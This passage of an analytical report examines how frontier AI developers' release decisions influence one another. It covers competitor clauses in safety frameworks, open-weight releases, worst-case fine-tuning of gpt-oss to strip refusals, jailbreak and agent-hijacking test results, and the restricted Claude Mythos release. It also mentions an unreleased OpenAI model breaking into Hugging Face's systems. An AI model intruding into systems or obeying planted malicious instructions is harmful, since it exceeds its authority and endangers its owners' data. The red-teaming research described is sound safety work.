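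On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer put a fair value on their mortgage securities. Banks became reluctant to lend to one another, and central banks had to supply emergency cash. UBS recognised the extent of its exposure the same month. By then the index had been falling for months. The pattern seems to have ended for UBS only when the bank could no longer assume it could sell its assets.

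Economists disagree about how much of the later damage came from information. Longstaff found that changes in the index predicted movements in share prices and bond yields up to three weeks ahead. He concluded that trouble spread to other markets mainly because cash became scarce and investors demanded more compensation for risk, not because subprime losses gave them information about other assets. Gorton found in *Information, Liquidity, and the (Ongoing) Panic of 2007* that the usual links between the index and the underlying bonds broke down once short-term lending against securities dried up. After that, a fall in the index could mean that mortgages were getting worse, or only that someone urgently wanted protection. Both findings are compatible with the claim that the index first made subprime risk visible, but they suggest that it conveyed bad news less precisely once the panic had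 begun.

### How well the precedent fits AI releases

Both cases centre on a few firms, the three banks that stood out among those that kept super-senior tranches and the handful of frontier AI developers. The banks, however, operated in a market with thousands of other investors, some of whom did detailed research because they could profit greatly by proving the banks wrong. Few outsiders can make money by showing that an AI model is dangerous.

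AI model launches are much easier to see than banks' mortgage positions were. Outsiders could not tell how much mortgage risk a bank had kept or whether it had switched to betting against mortgages, and senior managers at UBS could not see their own bank's total. Information cascades need visible actions, so in this respect they are more likely among AI developers than they were among banks. Refusals are hard to see in both industries. Rivals could not see Wagner's decision to turn down the Abacus deal, just as they cannot see a developer's secret decision to hold back a model.

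The biggest difference between the two cases is probably that AI risk has no market price. No index falls when a developer's testers become worried, so pessimists cannot make their view public by trading on it. Shares in AI companies are a poor substitute because they mostly reflect expected revenue, and a model can be profitable for its owner while harming other people. The banks also held the risk themselves and had to record losses when prices fell, whereas a developer can read bad news about a capability, disagree with it and carry on without any immediate loss. UBS did not act on the index for months, which suggests that even a public price may be too weak a signal if ignoring it brings no immediate loss.

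A developer can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and this gets easier if competitors withdraw theirs, because it then loses fewer customers. Banks found it harder to sell mortgage securities when other banks were selling too. UBS's traders were convinced that they could sell about $50 billion of super-senior tranches at short notice, but that was impossible once everyone wanted to sell. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to withdraw than any mortgage security was to sell, since their developers cannot take them back at all.

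AI developers have no exact equivalent of a joint bank rescue, because a government can refill a bank's capital but can't undo the harm from a dangerous model in the same way. But companies that fail together may still share the blame. A developer that releases a dangerous capability alone will probably face lawsuits and new rules aimed at it, while one that released the same capability as everybody else can say that it followed industry practice. Keynes argued in 1931 that bankers could similarly escape blame if they went bankrupt in the conventional way along with their fellows. The chance to share blame gives developers a reason to act alike, whatever they believe about safety.

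The closest parallel is between credit ratings and the standard safety evaluations that several developers share. Government tests could play the same role. But AI companies also run many of their own tests and can examine the results in detail, whereas at UBS the rating largely replaced the bank's own assessment. The mortgage case suggests checking how much of the evidence behind each developer's safety decision would still hold if one widely used test turned out to be wrong.

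## Safety policies that allow weaker safeguards after a rival's release

The safety frameworks of several AI developers let them accept weaker safeguards on their own models if a competitor has released a similar model with less protection. These clauses are clear public evidence that rivals' releases can affect a developer's safety decisions, but the reasoning behind them differs from that of an information cascade.

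In October 2025, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, published *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording varies a great deal between frameworks, and some of the companies have since changed theirs.

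### What the clauses allow

The most detailed clause is section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it

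- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI added this clause in April 2025, and its first framework, from 2023, contained nothing similar. Rivals' releases can also affect ordinary decisions, which section 4.2 covers. Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, a group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group considers, among other things, the risk that other developers' models already create, using any public evidence of how well those developers protect them. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this comparison, so a rival's release could change an ordinary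 decision without rigorous confirmation, and perhaps without any public notice.

Anthropic's clause began as an emergency exception in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. The rival did not need to have released anything, so a forecast about its next model could be enough. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body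 whose members in mid-2025 were the same six companies, Anthropic also promised to stay more conservative than the other developer.

Anthropic kept this wording in May 2025 and replaced the policy with version 3 in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition depends on how close the rival is, whereas the older clause depended on how well the rival protected its model. On Semafor's account, Anthropic could continue development because of a competitor with excellent safeguards, which fits the race models better than the argument from marginal risk.

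In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed this sentence, its broadest on the subject, in September 2025, but kept the narrower point that some measures do little good unless the whole industry applies them. It can also still recommend weaker security for a model that is no more capable than others already available.

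Google DeepMind also changed its reason for lowering security. The Frontier Model Forum quotes the earlier text, which referred to widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September text refers to publicly available models with weaker security. Under the earlier reason, a developer learns from rivals' outcomes, taking their uneventful releases as evidence that a capability is safe. The later reason would hold even if the capability were known to be dangerous, because better security on one model achieves little if a thief can get the same capability elsewhere.

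Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, went furthest in making a model's danger depend on what else was available. A model met the framework's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would meet the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other. The framework also applied only to models that exceeded the most advanced ones in existence, so a rival's stronger model could take Meta's out of its scope.

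Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, mostly removed this problem. Meta now mainly considers whether a model would "substantially contribute to" a catastrophic scenario, and it compares several of its scenarios with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so a rival's AI model does not raise the baseline. The older test still applies in one part of the critical threshold, to risks that Meta cannot mitigate in a planned release. Meta still tests comparable outside models and considers incidents involving them, but no clause appears to let it weaken its safeguards because of a rival. However, the new version is more permissive about high-risk models, for which the rule changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

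Microsoft and Amazon both consider how much a model adds beyond the tools people already have, and Microsoft counts open-weight models among those tools. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons with competitors could play a role, though neither company explicitly provides for lowering its safeguards.

### The argument from marginal risk

A developer could judge every new model against a fixed baseline, such as the world in 2023, or count only the risk that the model adds to what already exists. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a fixed baseline would be clear and consistent. But it would ignore real changes in the threats people face, and could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

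Some frameworks combine the two approaches. OpenAI measures High biological capability against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model. A rival's release can therefore change the safeguards they require for a capability, but not how dangerous they consider it.

Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help to build a weapon, and a rival's model already helps anyone who asks. If 95 of them would use the rival's model anyway, a second developer's strict safeguards stop only the other five. Those safeguards also take time and money, and they probably turn away some legitimate users. OpenAI writes that a rival's unprotected release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk, and Anthropic argued that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk.

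Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, and that using it to justify weaker safeguards after a rival's release is intuitively reasonable. They also find some precedents. Virus researchers may consider it fairly low-risk for one more laboratory to work with a pathogen that several others already study, although strict regulators oversee that work. European transport rules require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But that requirement limits how dangerous a newcomer can be, while a competitor clause lets a careful company move towards the standards of a careless one. The GovAI researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

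### What GovAI's researchers object to

The weapon example depends almost entirely on the figure of 95. People who want to do harm may not know that the rival's model would help them, or may find it harder to use, particularly if it is an open-weight model they have to run themselves. If only 60 of the 100 would use the rival's model, weakening the second developer's safeguards could bring in the other 40 and raise total harm by two thirds. To stay within the release example's limit of about 15 percent extra harm, at least 87 of the 100 would already have to be using the rival's model, and nobody can count such people. Some of those already using it might also gain from a second model, since two models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone.

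For other kinds of harm, the argument is weaker still. Bad health advice and chatbots that worsen users' mental illness harm more people as more people use unsafe models. A company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own customers, most of whom were perhaps not using the rival's product. The risk of losing control of a model also adds up across companies. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent, and several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

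Even when the argument is sound in principle, a developer needs facts about its rival that are hard to get. Assessing its own model is already difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model required them. A rival's published results may come from different tests or overstate what its model can do, and companies keep some safeguards secret. Outsiders observing a model's behavior may miss protections its developer added before release. Companies sometimes evaluate one another's models, which helps, but Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks do not explain how a developer would compare itself with a rival. They also suspect that companies overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of rivals, especially under competitive pressure.

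Small increases in risk can also accumulate, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Eight releases that each raise the total risk by 10 percent would more than double it, even if each developer considered its own increase acceptable. The GovAI researchers also worry about a sudden drop in safeguards. If one developer abandons the usual standards, every company with a competitor clause has a reason to lower its own safeguards at the same time, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest.

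OpenAI's fourth condition responds to this objection, and its stated aim is to avoid a race to the bottom. If everyone measures accurately, the condition works, since no company that follows a careless rival can end up with weaker safeguards than that rival. But it fails if developers consistently underestimate their competitors' safeguards. Suppose a careless rival's safeguards stop 50 percent of attempts at misuse. Each developer that follows underestimates the weakest competitor's safeguards by a fifth, then aims to be five percentage points better than its estimate. The first developer estimates 40 percent and settles at 45. The second compares itself with the first, estimates 36 percent and settles at 41, and the third ends up at about 38. Each believes its safeguards are stronger than the weakest competitor's, when they are actually weaker.

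The requirement to share information should help, because a company can object if it learns that a competitor has underrated its safeguards. The industry body suggests a less demanding approach, in which developers could commit to being as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to do the same. This would let them match a lower standard instead of having to exceed it.

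A company that used such a clause would also take a legal risk, because it would have acknowledged a danger, protected people against it and then reduced the protection. Williams and colleagues compare this to a case in which a worker develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine could claim that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. Regulators may also object. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI apparently lets developers compare the security of their models with that of open models, but it is less clear whether they can make the same comparison for other safeguards.

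### Why this is not a cascade

In an information cascade, a developer may release a model that failed a safety test because rivals' launches have persuaded it that the result was probably a false alarm. A developer that invokes a competitor clause may also release such a model, but it still believes the test result and launches because it thinks rivals' models already make the harm possible. OpenAI's clause applies only to capabilities that OpenAI considers dangerous, and OpenAI says a rival's release without safeguards could significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

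If an independent laboratory published a failed test of the rival's model, the developer in the cascade would have reason to take its own failed test seriously again, which could break the cascade. The developer relying on the clause would instead have better evidence that the clause's conditions were met. If the rival then improved its safeguards or withdrew the model, the argument for weaker safeguards would no longer hold, but section 4.3 does not say when OpenAI would have to restore its own safeguards. If the rival had released an open-weight model, the argument would continue to hold indefinitely.

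Public acknowledgement matters to other developers as well as to the public. A launch under a competitor clause is no evidence that a model is safe, but rivals won't know to disregard the launch as evidence unless the company announces that it relied on the clause.

### Where the two kinds of reasoning meet

The clause starts to resemble a cascade when a developer relies on an unverified belief about its rival. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a competitor's new model has reached a dangerous level, then sees it released without visible safeguards. A model below that level would need none. If a competitor would release a dangerous model this way only one time in five, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from one half to one sixth. If there is also a 50% chance that a dangerous model released this way has safeguards outsiders can't see, there is only a 1 in 12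 chance that a dangerous model is available without protection, which is the situation the clause describes.

Weak safeguards on a responsible company's model are mainly a sign that the model isn't very dangerous. They suggest that the harm is already available only if separate evidence shows that the model can cause it. Without that evidence, a manager who wants to launch can argue either that the rival must know the capability is safe, or that the rival is reckless and the harm is available anyway. Both arguments favor weaker safeguards, but they can't both be true of the same model. A simple check would be to make the manager choose one in writing before seeing what that choice would allow. A developer that chose the second argument would then have to test the rival's model and show that it was dangerous.

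Developers can also copy one another's beliefs about a rival. Suppose one company wrongly concludes that a competitor's model is dangerous and unprotected, and weakens its own safeguards. A second company sees two models that seem poorly protected, takes this as confirmation, and weakens its safeguards too, much as participants in Eyster and colleagues' experiment counted the same evidence twice. Both decisions rest on one mistaken estimate, but two models now have weak safeguards. If the first company's model really is dangerous, there is now a dangerous, poorly protected model, as that company had wrongly believed before. OpenAI's conditions only partly protect against this. They require OpenAI to announce the change and support its claim that it is still more protective than the rival, but not to publish the evidence that the rival's model is dangerous.

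### Whether anyone has used the clauses

Williams and colleagues name no case in which a company had used one of these clauses by October 2025. Companies have considered competitors' models when making release decisions, as OpenAI did when it decided in 2025 to publish open-weight models, but they can do so without lowering the safeguards their frameworks require. OpenAI would have to announce any change it made under section 4.3. The GovAI brief describes no such promise from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Amazon, so a change at one of those companies might go unnoticed.

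OpenAI's best-known decisions of 2026 favored stricter safeguards. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework and said that it required stronger safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. Neither decision shows whether the Safety Advisory Group took rivals' models into account under section 4.2.

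At the end of that month OpenAI published an essay on keeping people in control of AI. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If so, OpenAI would struggle to meet the first condition of its own clause, which requires rigorous confirmation that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The company also said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and argued that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind.

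It is unclear whether section 4.3 will survive, because OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had earlier broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company's main reason was that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. The clause about rivals is one of the newer parts. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside organisations would help with the revision, and that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July.

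OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of November. The guidelines it updated in October were its Model Spec, a separate document about how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of development, which OpenAI said slowed its releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and its rules for accepting risk make no exception for a rival's weaker safeguards. But OpenAI says there that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework as well, so the April 2025 clause presumably still applies until the new version replaces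 it.

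## DeepSeek-R1 and the open-weight releases that followed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1-preview, four months earlier, but according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 was the first really capable open one. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. By August 2025 Moonshot AI, Alibaba and OpenAI had released strong open-weight models too.

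Open-weight releases give rivals more evidence than other launches do. Anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do, so rivals don't have to infer its capabilities from the developer's decision to launch, though they still can't see the developer's unpublished test results.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about safety

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates the model's own safety as "moderate", about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It acknowledges that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training of a public model could undo its protections. DeepSeek reports that the rating rises to a "superior standard" when the company's risk control system runs alongside the model, but people who run R1 on their own computers can leave that system out.

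DeepSeek has since revised the paper, and rivals may not have had this statement in January 2025. Even with it, they would have learned mainly how well R1 resists harmful requests compared with other models, and little about how much R1 would help a skilled person who had removed its protections. The launch was therefore weak evidence that releasing open weights at this level was safe.

### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

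On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI said in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that open models would speed up research, help organisations that cannot afford proprietary models, and spread access to capable models "created in the US". The last reason hints at competition with China. OpenAI did not argue that other companies' releases had shown open weights to be safe.

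Sam Altman had said in July that the models needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tests addressed whether an attacker could train the larger model up to High capability under the Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Only the answer to the second question depends on what rivals have released.

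### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Developers had usually tested open-weight models as released, often by measuring their refusal rates on unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

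The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes inserted by OpenAI's o3 model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

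The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model scored below o3 on every test, and no model got through any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but on a live system somebody would probably notice.

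The gains in biology were larger, mostly because the model no longer refused and could browse the web. An attacker with far less money could probably achieve much of this. Even so, o3 did better on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and the fine-tuned model led by only one point on that test. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area.

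Three outside groups reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging protocols and a new test with questions that models could not have seen online.

### What the comparison with other open models supports

OpenAI compared its fine-tuned model with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and R1-0528, an update of R1. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest, but not by much. It matched Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, was slightly better than R1-0528 at finding mistakes in published protocols, and scored within the margin of error of all three on long questions about biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially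 advance them.

This conclusion depended on which rival models were out when OpenAI made the comparison. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. Moonshot and Alibaba released their models after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so SecureBio tested neither. OpenAI tested those two itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which made the release look less significant.

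On a test called TroubleshootingBench, however, both the released and the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin. The test is based on 52 protocols that scientists wrote up from their own laboratory work and that could not be found online. Every model scored below 36.4 percent, the cutoff for the top fifth of experts. But this may be the most relevant test for somebody struggling to make an experiment work, and it is where gpt-oss most clearly improved on what was already available.

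Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the malicious training. The other three would presumably have scored higher with the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. The researchers showed that a determined attacker could not bring gpt-oss to High capability, but they have no such result for the others, including Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, so another developer could not cite their paper as evidence that the existing open models were safe.

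Test scores also don't measure how many people can use a model. OpenAI advertised that the larger gpt-oss runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the smaller one needs 16. More people can misuse a model that is easy to run, even if it scores no higher than its rivals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for differences in how easy models are to run or fine-tune.

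They also warn of what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep, in which a series of open-weight releases reaches dangerous levels though no single release is a clear leap. OpenAI's first question guards against this because it compares the model with a fixed threshold. A company that asks only the second question has no such limit, and each of its releases raises the baseline for everyone else.

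### Independent tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. It called R1-0528 the most secure of DeepSeek's models, but with a common jailbreak, a prompting technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those American models to obey malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their work.

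These results matter most to businesses that use the models, because a hijacked agent can send out its owner's passwords. They are less relevant to deliberate misuse, since an attacker who has downloaded a model can train away its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, claimed that "American AI dominates" when he announced the findings, which gave Chinese companies and their customers a reason to treat the findings as political.

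Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, according to the same announcement. Most of that rise must have come before the results, so it doesn't show how customers reacted to them. Later evidence suggests that price and ability mattered more to customers. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight model, making it much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while newer open models can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

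The results did not visibly slow releases either. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, five weeks after the DeepSeek tests, and CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring and published results on capability and cost but none on safeguards, so its results do not show whether DeepSeek had fixed the earlier problems.

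Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with better safeguards. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), publicly known attacks never hijacked the model, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. It may have added these safeguards because of the criticism of DeepSeek, or because companies won't buy agents that are easy to hijack.

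Testers had a short opportunity to influence the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In their tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

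These findings gave Moonshot reasons both to release Kimi K3 and to hold it back. Kimi K3 was well behind models that companies had already released, but those models had safeguards that it lacked. It was also stronger than any open-weight model that CAISI had tested, which is the more relevant comparison because nobody can take back released weights. Cloutier and colleagues counted Kimi K3 among the open models in August, so Moonshot evidently went ahead with the release.

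### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about three to eight months.

| Who estimated it | When | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
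| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, as reported by NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. UK AISI put it at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure open models are catching up. The Decoder reports that the gap is widening by CAISI's measurements and holding steady by those of the firm Artificial Analysis, but it suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones.

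Companies choose which public results to report. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of which used unpublished questions, it matched GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. A rival that relied on DeepSeek's figures would think open models were six months further ahead than they were. Epoch AI's estimate equates a four-month gap with 8 points on its index, and at that rate six months is about 12 points. The rival could release an open model 12 points better than V4 Pro and believe it was adding nothing new. OpenAI avoided this mistake with gpt-oss by testing the other models itself.

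By autumn 2026, Xiaomi, Meta and Mistral had also released open-weight models (MiMo-V2.6, Muse Glimmer and Mistral Large 4, respectively), but Epoch AI still ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model in cybersecurity.

### Learning, competition or falling cost

The release of gpt-oss does not look like an information cascade. OpenAI ran its own tests, published favourable results, and said that they informed its decision, so there is no sign that it set aside contrary evidence. It used rivals' models to measure what attackers could already get, which is reasoning about marginal risk. But the comparison might have turned out differently if Moonshot and Alibaba had not released their models that summer. OpenAI has not said whether it would then have withheld the model for advancing the open frontier or released it for being below High capability.

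It is harder to tell whether the Chinese companies treated rivals' releases as evidence of acceptable risk, because they disclose so little. NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K3, lists the model's testing data as undisclosed. Moonshot, the model's developer, may have had worrying results and discounted them because DeepSeek and Z.ai had already released similar models, or it may never have tested for dangerous capabilities. If it never tested, it had no evidence to set aside, and other developers can learn almost nothing about safety from its release.

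The commercial motives are easier to see. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. Kimi K3 reached the top of a popular ranking of coding models within hours of its launch, and David Sacks argued that, given such developments, the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation, as NDTV reports. He took the launch as evidence of how fast a rival was moving and drew no conclusion from it about risk.

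Falling costs also explain part of the sequence of releases. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best available models within a year. As the same methods become cheaper, developers can release similar models around the same time without imitating each other.

Some followers may also learn directly from the leaders' models. The White House claimed that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distillation, training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, but some experts doubt this, as Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is weak at hacking. If Moonshot did distill Fable, a closed launch can give rivals capabilities as well as evidence about their risk.

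No one has published the evidence that would best distinguish between these explanations, such as a developer's risk estimates from before and after a rival's launch. Based on public evidence, competition and falling costs explain most of the sequence of releases, even if developers learned nothing about safety from their rivals' releases.

### Why an irreversible release is different

Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, it could no longer add safeguards or withdraw the model, which it can do with a model on its own servers. An open-weight developer should therefore be wary of taking closed launches as evidence, because they show at most that a capability is acceptable behind the other company's safeguards.

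Closed launches may also be weaker evidence than they seem. In the release example, a bad launch does 9 units of harm, so launching requires odds of 9:1. If a closed developer would notice the problem and withdraw its model after a third of that harm, it needs odds of only 3:1. The first closed developer still holds if its test fails, since its odds are then 4:3. But if it launches, the second launches even after a failed test, because its odds are still 4:1. The two launches therefore reveal only the first developer's test result, and the correct odds after seeing both are 12:1. An open-weight developer whose own test fails should then put the odds at 4:1 and hold. If it counts both launches as independent evidence, it puts them at 12:1 and releases the weights.

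Developers can reduce the risk by offering a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a serious incident follows within a year at 65 percent of unsafe levels, and that incidents are equally likely at any time. Six months of hosted use would expose about 41 percent of unsafe levels before the weights came out. The 11 days that Moonshot planned for Kimi K3 would expose about 3 percent. Even a year of hosted use without incidents wouldn't show what happens once people remove the safeguards, because a hosted model keeps them.

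After a model's weights are released, a public disclosure of its risks can still persuade other developers to hold back their own releases, but it cannot reduce the harm from models people have already downloaded. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Z.ai cannot recall the model. Firefox's developers can make the best use of this finding, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

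A warning about a capability is most useful before anyone releases the first open-weight model that has it. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, the leading closed developer has roughly that long to publish a failed test and convince the companies trailing it. Each month it keeps the result private leaves those companies less time to act.

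## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the launches after it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not offer the model to the public. In doing so, it warned rivals about a new level of hacking ability before any of them had released a model to match it. Rivals could see that a leading developer had limited a release and why, so their next releases are a rough test of how developers respond to such a warning.

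### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason for restricting its release. In the company's tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to fix software, but attackers could use it too. Anthropic therefore gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. The AI vendor WaveSpeed names eleven of the partners in this programme, Project Glasswing. Several, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, so some of Anthropic's rivals could try the model themselves.

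Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. It had concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low in the areas the policy covers, such as biological weapons and misaligned models. It discussed hacking in a separate chapter. No published threshold governed the decision, so rivals had no rule to compare with their own.

Anthropic staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Rivals received no official word of it for the next six weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company broke its own policy by publishing its account of the risks too late.

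OpenAI had also delayed a model, GPT-2, in 2019. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI did so out of general caution, and that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Anthropic instead named a specific ability, which other developers could look for in their own models.

### What the UK institute measured

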